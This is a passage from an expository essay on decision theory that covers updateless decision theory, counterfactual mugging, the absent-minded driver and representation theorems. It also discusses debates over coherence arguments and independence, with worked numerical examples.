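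A coin toss helps less here, because the AIs want the same thing but disagree about which combination opens the lock. Whichever lost the toss would expect the successor to try the wrong one. They might both accept a successor that committed to trying both combinations, but that plan wouldn't maximise expected utility under any single prior. An attempt is worth a dollar only if its chance of success is above 2/3, and two different combinations can't both be that likely.

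## Choosing a policy without updating

In August 2009, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent never revises the probabilities it uses to value its options. Dai considers what output an agent's decision procedure should give for each possible input, where an input is everything the agent remembers and perceives.

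A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent gives each policy π the value

value of π = Σ over w of P(w) × U(what happens in w if the agent follows π),

where w ranges over the possible worlds and P(w) is the prior probability of w. It picks the policy with the highest value, makes its observation, and does what the policy prescribes for that observation. So the agent does respond to what it sees. The observation determines which part of the policy applies, while the probabilities in the formula stay as they were.

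An agent may also be unsure what a policy would lead to, even in a world it fully understands, because it can't always do the mathematics needed to work out the consequences. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, allows for this by replacing P(w) with the probability that events would take a given course if the agent followed the policy.

McAllister distinguishes Dai's original theory, in which an agent compares possible acts for the one observation it has made, from a later improvement, in which it compares whole policies before observing anything. The formula above belongs to the improved version. Suppose two copies of an agent wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each can press button A or B, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. If each copy considers only what to do in its own room, neither has a reason to favour either button, so both may press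 A. An agent that compares policies can choose "A in room 1, B in room 2", which wins, over "A in both rooms", which loses.

### How an agent that never updates can still learn

Dai uses an urn example to show that his theory can reproduce Bayesian reasoning. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score over all possible draw orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn.

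A Bayesian would get 4/9 by conditioning, but the updateless agent gets it from the original probabilities. Half of the possible orders begin with red, and its answer after a red ball affects the score only in those. In 4/9 of them the second ball is also red, so an answer of q contributes

0.50 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the policy's value. This is highest when q is 4/9. Conditioning on the first ball would remove the 0.50 at the front, which makes no difference to the best q.

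The agent didn't have to consider the orders that begin with white, because its answer after a red ball has no effect on them. *Towards a New Decision Theory* makes the general point that an agent can ignore the worlds in which it never receives its present input, without setting their probabilities to zero, provided that what happens there doesn't depend on its answer.

### Counterfactual mugging

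In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov described a problem in which what happens in the other worlds does depend on the agent's answer. Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

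| Policy | Result if tails | Result if heads | Expected gain before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The updateless agent pays because, by its prior, the policy of paying is worth 0.50 × (−$100) + 0.50 × $10,000 = $4,950. An agent that has conditioned on tails gives heads a probability of zero. Paying costs it $100 and gains it nothing, so it refuses.

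Nesov removes the usual reasons for handing over the money. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't gain from a reputation for paying. It also couldn't commit to paying in advance, because it didn't know about the game. If it had known, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 unless it paid Omega, and then even a forward-looking agent would pay.

The encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay when Omega asks for the money. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory values an act by what it would be evidence for. Both kinds of agent would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

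Omega need not be a perfect predictor. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability r, whatever the agent's policy. Paying is then worth 0.50 × (−$100) + 0.50 × r × $10,000, and refusing is worth 0.50 × (1 − r) × $10,000. Paying is better whenever r is above 0.505, so a human who predicts people's choices slightly better than chance could take Omega's place.

### Where the planning argument breaks down

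Brown's argument that an agent should plan to condition needs the plan's expected utility to split into separate terms, with each prescribed act in only one of them. In Nesov's problem, the act prescribed for tails appears in both:

value of a plan = 0.50 × (gain after tails, given the plan's act on tails) + 0.50 × (gain after heads, given the plan's act on tails).

A conditioning agent chooses the act that maximises the first term, so it refuses. Refusing raises the first term by $50 but lowers the second by $5,000. The arithmetic in Brown's proof is correct and the agent's evidence is reliable, but here the agent can't maximise the two terms separately.

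Ghirardato's theorem also gives the conditioning agent no reason to pay. His version of dynamic consistency compares acts that have the same outcomes outside the event the agent learns. Paying and refusing have different outcomes if the coin lands heads, so his condition doesn't require the agent to rank them after tails as it did before the toss. An agent can therefore satisfy both his premises, condition correctly, and still abandon the plan it ranked highest before the toss.

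This also limits the result that expected-utility maximisers lose nothing by forgetting closed branches. The heads term cancels in Yudkowsky's switch game, but not in Omega's game. Even an agent whose utility is linear in money can lose $4,950 in expected value by considering only the branches still open.

### Whether the agent should pay

One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega would then have told anyone who refuses to pay after tails that they had just missed $10,000, and they would have wished they were the sort of person who pays. Heads and tails are equally likely before the toss, so an agent should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying after tails.

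Another reader replies that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed, and that giving up $100 doesn't improve the agent's chance of getting anything. This reply assumes that the agent should judge the act by its present probabilities, an assumption that an updateless agent rejects. The first argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that an agent should still act on what it would have wanted before the toss.

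A third reader offers a more ordinary case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you with his own money. It loses. Most people would agree that they owe Bob $100, even though repaying him can no longer win them the prize. But other readers point out that you will go on living next to Bob and may want him to do the same again. It's also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay a loss. People's intuition about Bob may therefore come from the friendship rather than from the fact that the ticket could have won.

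The discussion also includes a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. Whether UDT recommends paying therefore depends on how likely the agent originally thought it was to meet each predictor, and the agent keeps using those original probabilities after Omega turns up.

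UDT has to evaluate policies from some earlier state of knowledge, though some readers think it is plainly wrong to use an old prior when a better-informed one is available. If the agent could replace its prior with everything it knows now, that would include the fact that the coin landed tails, and it would have no reason to pay. The formula takes P(w) as given and doesn't specify how early the state of knowledge should be. The choice can matter a great deal, as it did for the couple who had never agreed on a fallback.

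### A toss after which refusing always costs more

An agent that refuses Omega after tails is $100 richer than an agent that pays. A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma removes this advantage. Omega, now a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

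| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

After heads, an agent that treats its choice after tails as fixed can save $100 by refusing, whatever that choice is. The same is true in reverse after tails. An agent that reasons this way in both cases ends up with nothing, while one that follows the best policy ends up with $9,900. The situation is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the two players are the same agent after heads and after tails.

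One supporter of the argument could not think of a situation in which an agent that ignores closed branches is certain to end up richer than an updateless agent. No such situation exists if the agents share a prior that gives every world a positive probability and their payoffs depend only on their policies. If another policy did better in every world, it would have a higher prior expected value, so the updateless agent would have chosen it.

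A critic replies that an agent can pay in this game without caring about the closed branch. The result of the toss is irrelevant to the agent, so it can expect to make the same choice either way. If it pays after heads, it would also have paid after tails. Omega will have predicted this and will pay it $10,000 in the actual world. The critic compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a smaller visible sum. Agents who leave the visible sum do so to get the million themselves.

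The variant's defender concedes this point but suggests asking for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. Because the two choices then differ, an agent can't simply infer one from the other and may have to compare whole policies. This weakens the critic's reply but doesn't quite defeat it, because an agent that would pay $200 for the sake of $10,000 would almost certainly pay $100 as well, so it may still expect its choices to match.

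The critic's agent, which cares only about the actual world but expects its choices in different branches to match, would still refuse in Nesov's original problem, because once the coin has landed tails, its choice affects only the $100 in the actual world. The variant is therefore a good argument against treating one's choices in other branches as fixed, but it doesn't prove that an agent should make a sacrifice for a branch that never happened.

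### The absent-minded driver

Updating can also lead an agent away from its best plan when nobody is predicting its choices. In an example Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, a driver will come to two exits on a motorway. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

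Since he can't tell the exits apart, his policy must be the same at both. Let p be the probability that he drives on at each exit. He passes both with probability p², and leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), so before he sets off the policy is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, so he does better by randomising.

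Now suppose he has adopted this plan and reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit, but he reaches the second on only two thirds of trips. If he counts every arrival at an exit equally, he gives himself a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.60 of being at the first. From the second exit, driving on with probability p is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. He therefore values the policy at

0.60 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.40 × (4 − 3p).

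| Probability of driving on | Value before setting off | Value he calculates at an exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the exit, the driver prefers to drive on with probability 1/3. If he switches to that policy at both exits, his average payoff falls from 1.33 to 1. He has learned only what he expected to learn, since he was certain to reach an exit.

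In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a September 2009 post, Dai solves the problem by choosing p once, from the starting point. The driver receives the same input at each exit and drives on with probability 2/3. He never has to work out how likely he is to be at the first exit.

Others have tried to keep that probability and still avoid the conflict. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a paper with the same title as Dai's post, find that the considerations at an exit differ from those at the start, but that there is no inconsistency. On their approach, the driver at an exit decides only what to do there, taking his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then driving on with probability p at this one is worth

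0.60 × p × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.40 × (4 − 3p) = 1.2p + 1.6 − 1.2p = 1.6.

The value is the same for every p, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. The calculation in the table went wrong because it changed his behaviour at both exits while counting long trips twice, once at each exit.

Dai objects that this standard is more complicated than the original plan and can allow policies that the plan rules out. It also fails if the driver can't randomise. At each exit, he should do the opposite of what he would do at the other, so neither always driving on nor always leaving meets the standard. Yet he can see from the start that always driving on is the better of the two.

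Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the conflict to the driver updating as a "thirder" would in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice and can't remember an earlier waking. Thirders count each waking separately, as the driver above counts each arrival at an exit. On the "halfer" response, arriving at an exit doesn't change the driver's probabilities for the possible trips, because every trip includes at least one exit, so his plan is still best. According to Milano and Perea, however, most papers on the driver's problem find that the original plan is no longer best once he sees an exit and updates. One of their two solutions lets him consider how absent-minded he is before he decides.

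UDT gives the right decision, but Dai accepts that it doesn't tell the driver what to believe about where he is, which he finds unsatisfying as an account of knowledge. A later commenter on his post denies that there is anything to believe, because on a long trip the driver is at both exits at different times, so "I am at the first exit and not the second" has no single truth value for the trip. The driver can condition only on having reached at least one exit, which was certain from the start.

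### Two vaccines and a placeholder

Dai's doubts about independence are older than UDT. In a June 2009 post, he argued that the axiom seems to make no sense for indexical uncertainty, uncertainty about who, where or when one is in the world. In his example, someone copies an agent while it sleeps. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The agent wants at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works.

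To see the conflict with independence, suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to work. The two agents are identical, so they will press the same button. If both press A or both press B, they succeed with probability 0.50. If both press C, one of them is sure to get the vaccine that works.

From inside a room, C looks like an even lottery between the other two buttons, because the agent is equally likely to be the original or the copy. By the independence axiom, if A and B are equally good, an even lottery between them is no better than either. But C is clearly better. The conflict disappears if the outcome describes what happens to both the original and the copy, such as "one gets vaccine A and the other gets vaccine B". But then, as Dai observed, the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision.

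Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents can trade across possible worlds. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent gives up $100 in the tails world in return for $10,000 in the heads world. He called independence an approximation that fails once agents can study what would have happened in other worlds.

Two months after the post about vaccines, Dai built this possibility into UDT. *Towards a New Decision Theory* represents the agent's preferences by a utility function on whole lists of histories, one for each world that the agent cares about. If the agent's preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, this function splits into a probability for each world and a utility for each history. The formula at the start of this section is that special case. Without such independence, the agent need not have a prior over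 worlds. The general form also covers the couple, whose product of expected utilities depends on what happens in all the worlds together.

Dai still used expected utility, but only to handle uncertainty about mathematics. An agent may not be able to prove what would follow from its choice, so Dai had it weigh the possible consequences by how likely they seem. He assumed this was the right method but described it as "a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved". In March 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

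### Does an updateless agent maximise expected utility?

An agent who pays Omega need not violate independence, though she seems to. In a direct choice, she would rather keep $100 than lose it, but when each option comes with an even chance of heads, she prefers the plan on which she loses it. One commenter on Garrabrant's claim about arguments for utility said the problem contradicts the axiom for this reason, but also noted that the heads part has no fixed value. Independence applies only when both options contain the same third lottery, and here heads pays $10,000 under one plan and nothing under the other. The agent is choosing between an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000 and a certainty of nothing, and an expected-utility maximiser can prefer the first.

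This fits the view of the readers who say that an updateless agent can obey independence if its options are policies. Eric Chen made a similar point when he asked Garrabrant whether updateless agents with suitably coherent preferences would still have utility functions. Garrabrant agreed that they would if "suitably coherent" included satisfying independence, but he saw no good reason for them to satisfy it, because he thinks the usual argument for the axiom rests on the assumption that agents update.

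Chen then asked what justifies the expected-utility formula in discussions of UDT. All the major representation theorems need some separability axiom, such as Independence or the Sure Thing Principle, which lets an agent value part of an option without considering the rest. If updateless agents can reject every such axiom, UDT can't just start from a formula that depends on one.

Garrabrant answered that an agent could choose policies without the formula. Each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes, and the agent adopts the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. The ranking must be complete and transitive, but it need not satisfy independence.

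The gambler whose risk weights give an even chance of an improvement a weight of 1/3 shows how this would work. If her utility is linear in money for sums this small, she values paying Omega at −$100 + 1/3 × $10,100, or about $3,267, so she pays. If the reward were only $150, she would value paying at −$100 + 1/3 × $250, or about −$17, and refuse. An updateless expected-utility maximiser would still pay, because the policy would be worth $25 to it. The gambler also judges whole policies by their original probabilities, but she violates independence, which the expected-utility maximiser satisfies.

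Garrabrant also distinguished "updateless" from UDT. He calls any agent updateless if it does not update on its observations and then forget the other possible worlds. UDT is a particular proposal, usually stated as maximising expected utility over policies. He didn't claim to have a complete theory of his own.

Nesov questioned whether coherence means anything for an agent that chooses a single policy. Coherence is a relation between decisions, and an agent that settles everything in one choice, in one situation, has no other decision for that choice to be coherent with. Garrabrant agreed, and said that this made it odd to state UDT in terms of expected utility.

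Chen went further, arguing that the agent's prior fixes the probabilities of the worlds, so choosing a policy just means choosing the prizes in a single lottery. Different agents may prefer different prizes, but none has to compare lotteries with different probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires. Savage's theorem avoids this problem because it keeps the agent's probabilities fixed and varies the outcomes. But it requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states and to satisfy the Sure Thing Principle, so it brings back the kind of axiom Chen was asking about.

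Nesov thinks that any decision theory needs some principle of coherence, although he finds it unclear what kind, and that this need counts against pure updatelessness. In his view, expected utility theory has agents update when they shouldn't, and updatelessness has no concept of coherence. Since both are incomplete, neither can be used to show that the other is mistaken.

Another critic asked why this should matter in Yudkowsky's switch game, where the agent can't affect the heads branch. Garrabrant replied that the argument for independence relies on ignoring closed branches. Because that is a mistake in counterfactual mugging, he said, we should be open to agents that refuse to ignore them elsewhere. He had not meant that the mugging applied directly to the coin in the switch game. He also conjectured that AI systems that understand themselves and can easily modify themselves might quickly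 become updateless, because they would settle on a decision procedure they did not want to change.

The mugging supports being open to such agents, but not the stronger claim that closed branches should count when the agent's choice has no effect on them. An updateless expected-utility maximiser pays Omega because paying changes what happens after heads, whereas moving Yudkowsky's switch doesn't change what happens in the closed branch.

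## What the representation still says about an agent that does not update

By Savage's theorem, the walker who leaves her umbrella at home under dark clouds "can be represented" as maximising expected utility with a 0.30 probability of rain. This might mean only that the number fits her choices, or also that she is 30% confident of rain, or even that she is choosing as she should. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, accept that the numbers fit whenever the axioms hold, but argue that the theorem alone gives no reason to believe either of the stronger claims.

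### What the walker chooses and what she believes

Meacham and Weisberg point out that describing a bank's cash machine as a human teller who never gets tired doesn't make it one. They also imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still chooses what keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

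A third walker might see the dark clouds and become 60% confident of rain, but still rank every act as she did before, out of habit. Her choices match the second walker's, so the theorem assigns both a 0.30 probability of rain. That describes the second walker's beliefs correctly but not those of the third, who has updated her beliefs but does not act on the new ones.

The figure of 0.30 also depends on the assumption, which Meacham and Weisberg find in the standard theorems, that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without it, other probabilities fit just as well. The table below gives rain the Bayesian probability of 0.60, multiplies the walker's utilities by 1.75 if the day is dry, and halves them if it rains.

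| Act | Dry (0.40) | Rain (0.60) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stroll without umbrella | 1.75 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stroll with umbrella | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

These are the expected utilities she had before she looked. An observer of her choices could therefore say either that she ignored the clouds, or that she conditioned on them perfectly and at the same moment came to care more about comfort on dry days and less on wet ones.

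We can draw conclusions about an agent's mind from the theorem only if we also assume that the agent's beliefs and desires are whatever the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg find plenty of evidence against this assumption as a claim about psychology. People leave the room to avoid a cockroach that they know to be harmless. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Most people also violate the axioms, and nobody has evidence about the minds of those who never would. If the assumption is instead a definition, such evidence cannot refute it, but then "she gives rain a probability of 0.30" only restates the walker's choices. Under that definition, people who violate the axioms would have no degrees of belief.

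### Whether she ought to choose that way

The usual argument from the theorem to a standard of rationality has the same gap. The argument is that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and expected utility can represent any preferences that do, so people ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply with the case of Jones, whose own beliefs and desires make drinking the malt whisky in front of him his best option, but who pours it down the sink. He violates no axiom as long as his preferences fit the beliefs and desires of some imaginary puritan. The third walker is in the same position with the umbrella.

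A defender could retreat to the weaker claim that people ought to choose *as if* they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think the theorem would then add nothing, because the axioms already specify which preferences are acceptable. The weaker claim also does not require anyone to update, since the second walker chooses as if she were maximising expected utility both before and after she looks.

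The philosopher David Christensen tries to close the gap with a norm that someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer staking a prize on B. This does count against the third walker, who thinks rain more likely than not but would rather stake a prize on a dry day. Christensen also wants the norm to show that degrees of belief should be probabilities, but Meacham and Weisberg find a mistake in that argument. Suppose we replace every probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Then 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 become −0.75, 0 and 3. The order hasn't changed, so the agent stakes its prizes as before, but the new numbers are not probabilities. Lyle Zynda responds that only the order is real, but on his view nobody can think rain *much* more likely than snow.

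### Putting the menu into the outcome

A representation can also fit too easily. Suppose a guest thinks it greedy to take the largest slice of cake on a plate. She takes the small slice when the plate holds a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. No utility function on slices fits both choices, because the first requires the small slice to have higher utility than the medium one and the second requires the opposite.

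But a utility function does fit if the outcomes include what she left on the plate.

| Outcome | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Medium slice, with a larger one left | 2 |
| Small slice | 1 |
| Medium slice, with no larger one left | 0 |
| Large slice | 0 |

This seems a fair account of what she cares about, but the same method works for any agent. If every outcome includes the whole menu, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks from each menu and 0 to everything else. No outcome appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Including the agent's history in the outcomes has the same effect. For example, a Bayesian who gets an extra 0.60 of utility from guessing red after a blue light would value that guess at 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80, the same as guessing blue. She could then guess red every time, like the unresponsive player. Meacham and Weisberg object that utility on this conception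 "is just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", which makes it trivial that people maximise it.

However, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over its outcomes, and enriching the descriptions of outcomes makes some of those lotteries impossible. If outcomes include the whole menu, the guest has to compare "the small slice from a plate of two" with "the medium slice from a plate of three". No host can offer her that choice, because any plate he brings holds either two slices or three. Her choices show which slice she likes best on each plate, but not how she ranks an outcome from one plate against an outcome from the other.

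Defending Allais's preferences by appeal to disappointment raises the same difficulty. The defence counts getting nothing after turning down a certain million as an outcome, so the agent must be able to rank a lottery with this prize even when nobody has offered her a certain million. Savage's theorem similarly required the walker to rank a wet, miserable stroll on a dry day. The agent might make such comparisons in her imagination, but we would then be relying on what she says rather than on what she chooses.

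### Limits on redescription

One way to keep the theory from becoming trivial is to fix the outcomes in advance and exclude from them the agent's beliefs, its method of deciding and events in other possible worlds. An agent may then prefer honest money to stolen money, since how it got the money is a fact about the world. But it can't prefer money it got without taking a risk to money it got by taking one, because whether a choice was risky depends on what the agent knew.

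This rule treats several of the earlier cases differently. It lets the guest care about what is left on the plate. It lets Alice and Bob have utilities that depend on whether the job offer came, but not on how likely it once seemed, so under the product rule they violate independence. But the rule is hard to defend as an account of what people can reasonably want. A person can care whether her children live in fear, and it would be odd if she couldn't also care whether she lives in fear herself.

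Another proposal allows any outcomes but requires the utility function to be simple. The guest's function passes, since "avoid the largest slice" is a short rule. A function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does is as long as a list of everything it does. The unresponsive player's supposed preference for red guesses after blue lights also looks contrived, and "she didn't update" is a shorter explanation. With this restriction, the claim that someone maximises expected utility becomes a prediction, because we can expect her to pursue the same simple goal in new situations. But the axioms don't mention simplicity, so the theorems give no reason to expect it. The requirement also suits some people badly. Someone who won't lie whatever the consequences follows a very short rule, but a utility function over whole courses of events that produced the same behaviour might be complicated.

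*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* led to a dispute in 2025 about what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes about an agent. In it, Anna Salamon defines a "VNM agent" as one that has a fixed utility function and always takes the option with the most expected utility. In the discussion that followed, she argued that applying the theorem to the world presupposes a mind that lasts, with lasting preferences and lasting beliefs about which physical actions get it which lotteries, although it updates those beliefs rationally. Another participant, Habryka, disagreed that the theorem assumes all this, and Salamon wondered whether he meant that an agent could have a new utility function at every moment. Someone else thought that without a lasting agent there would be nothing to call rational or irrational.

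Habryka is right about the proof, which concerns a single ranking of lotteries and involves no time or physical actions. Salamon's assumptions matter when we use the theorem to judge what someone does. Suppose the walker has seen that her umbrella stand is empty but keeps reaching into it for an umbrella. Her ranking of acts can still satisfy every axiom, because the theorem doesn't connect that ranking to how she moves her hand. To criticise her, we have to add that she should believe what she has seen about her options.

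Salamon also prefers to say that Alice and Bob violate independence, because she finds this more natural than saying that they satisfy it and also care about fair process. She gives an economy as another possible example, which she credits to Garrabrant. Someone who cares a lot about what happens in a flood spends her money preparing for one, which leaves her with less influence if no flood comes. Adding a chance of a flood can therefore change what the economy "wants" in dry years. Yet an economy can become more effective over time without having a fixed utility function.

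### Plans for every state of the evidence

Borhani and Green (2018), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, ask when expected utility can represent an agent's choices across all the evidence it might have. A plan assigns an act to each evidential state, a body of evidence the agent could have. The plan has an expected-utility representation if one set of probabilities and a utility for each act in each state of the world make the planned act best in every evidential state.

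Borhani and Green test plans with a version of the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win an election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. In Borhani and Green's version, if a plan prescribes the same act after every possible next piece of evidence, it must also prescribe that act before the evidence arrives.

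This test is not always enough. Suppose someone tosses two coins and tells the agent only a minimum number of heads and tails. The agent can choose act A, B or C, and adopts this plan.

| What the agent knows | Act |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | A |
| At least one head | B |
| At least one tail | C |
| Two heads | C |
| Two tails | B |
| One of each | A |

The plan passes, because the possible next pieces of evidence never all lead to the same act. But no probabilities and utilities fit it. The plan requires B to be better than C if there is at least one head, and also if there are two tails. These cases cover every outcome, so B must be better than C overall. The plan also requires C to be better than B if there is at least one tail, and also if there are two heads. These cases cover every outcome too, so C must be better than B overall, which is a contradiction.

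A stricter test would catch this plan by comparing every set of non-overlapping evidential states that covers the same possibilities. Borhani and Green show that even this test isn't sufficient. Their example, restated here with cards, has four suits and four acts, each numbered 1 to 4. If the agent learns the suit, it takes the act with the same number. If it learns only that the suit is 2 or 3, it takes act 1. For 3 or 4 it takes act 2, for 4 or 1 it takes act 3, and for 1 or 2 it takes act 4.

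Write V(j, k) for the probability of suit k multiplied by the utility of act j if the suit is k. Each hint then gives an inequality:

- 2 or 3: V(1,2) + V(1,3) > V(2,2) + V(2,3)
- 3 or 4: V(2,3) + V(2,4) > V(3,3) + V(3,4)
- 4 or 1: V(3,4) + V(3,1) > V(4,4) + V(4,1)
- 1 or 2: V(4,1) + V(4,2) > V(1,1) + V(1,2)

Adding these up and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

V(1,3) + V(2,4) + V(3,1) + V(4,2) > V(1,1) + V(2,2) + V(3,3) + V(4,4).

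But the right-hand side must be larger, because act 1 is best when the suit is known to be 1, and likewise for the other suits.

Such plans can't arise if the evidential states form a tree, meaning that only one route leads to each state. The censored reports about the coins don't form a tree, since the agent can reach "one of each" from "at least one head" or from "at least one tail". A paleontologist's counts of skeletons from two species don't form one either, since she can reach the same totals by finding either species last. For finite trees, Borhani and Green prove that a plan has an expected-utility representation exactly when it passes their original test.

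If the agent sees the first coin and then the second, its possible observations form a tree. Suppose it plans A before it sees either coin, B if the first lands heads, and C if the first lands tails. After seeing both coins, it plans C for two heads, B for tails then heads, and A otherwise. This plan looks as erratic as the one for the censored reports, but if each of the four results has probability 1/4, the following utilities fit it.

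| Result | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Heads, tails | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Tails, tails | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Before the agent sees a coin land, act A is worth 2.5, and B and C are worth 2.25 each. If the first coin lands heads, A is still worth 2.5, but B is worth 3 and C is worth 1.5. If it lands tails, B is worth 1.5 and C is worth 3.

We therefore learn little about whether an agent uses its evidence well from knowing that it has a representation of this kind. The unresponsive player who guesses red before the light comes on and after either colour has one, since an independence prior fits her guesses. The representation does rule out a player who guesses red before the light comes on but blue after either colour.

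Some plans that fail the test do have a representation when the evidence doesn't form a tree. In the example of the censored reports, an agent might give two heads and two tails a probability of 2/7 each, and one of each a probability of 3/7. Offered a bet that the coins match or a bet that they differ, it first bets on a match, which has a probability of 4/7. If it learns that there is at least one head, it divides 3/7 by 5/7, gets a probability of 3/5 that the coins differ, and changes its bet. It does the same if it learns that there is at least one tail. So it starts by betting on a match even though it knows that either report will make it change its bet.

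Borhani and Green call this kind of rationality naïve. The agent assigns a probability of 5/7 to each of the two reports, but these probabilities should add up to 1 if exactly one report will come. A more careful agent would ask how the speaker chooses between the reports when both are true. If he tosses a fair coin, each report has a probability of 1/2, and the chance that the coins differ stays at 3/7 (1.5/7 divided by 1/2). The agent would then have no reason to change its bet. Borhani and Green conclude that their version of expected utility may be better as a rule of thumb than as a definition of rational choice.

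### Whether other agents must waste something

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. They infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves the claim.

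The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey derive a representation from axioms and don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent that ignores evidence can also easily meet Wald's standard. Always guessing red in the ball game isn't dominated, since no other policy does as well if the ball is red. The unresponsive player does badly by her own prior, but her strategy isn't dominated until she also trades with someone like Lewis's bettor.

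Money-pump arguments are meant to support the axioms, but EJT points out that they aren't theorems, because they need substantive premises about how agents choose. His main example concerns completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. She isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. EJT calls this a preferential gap. She could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without acting against any of her preferences.

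To avoid this, she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg with the dollar, so she keeps the album. EJT argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose it did. She has turned down A, so the policy rules out B, which she likes less than A, and leaves her with C, which she likes even less than B. By transitivity she prefers A to both. But then everything available later is worse than something she could have had earlier, and she would have foreseen this and taken A.

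The policy requires her to remember options that are no longer open. When she chooses between the album and the egg alone, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, but it still determines what she does. Like the resolute gambler, she rejects Gustafsson's premise that only the reachable parts of a decision tree matter. EJT adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps avoids those too.

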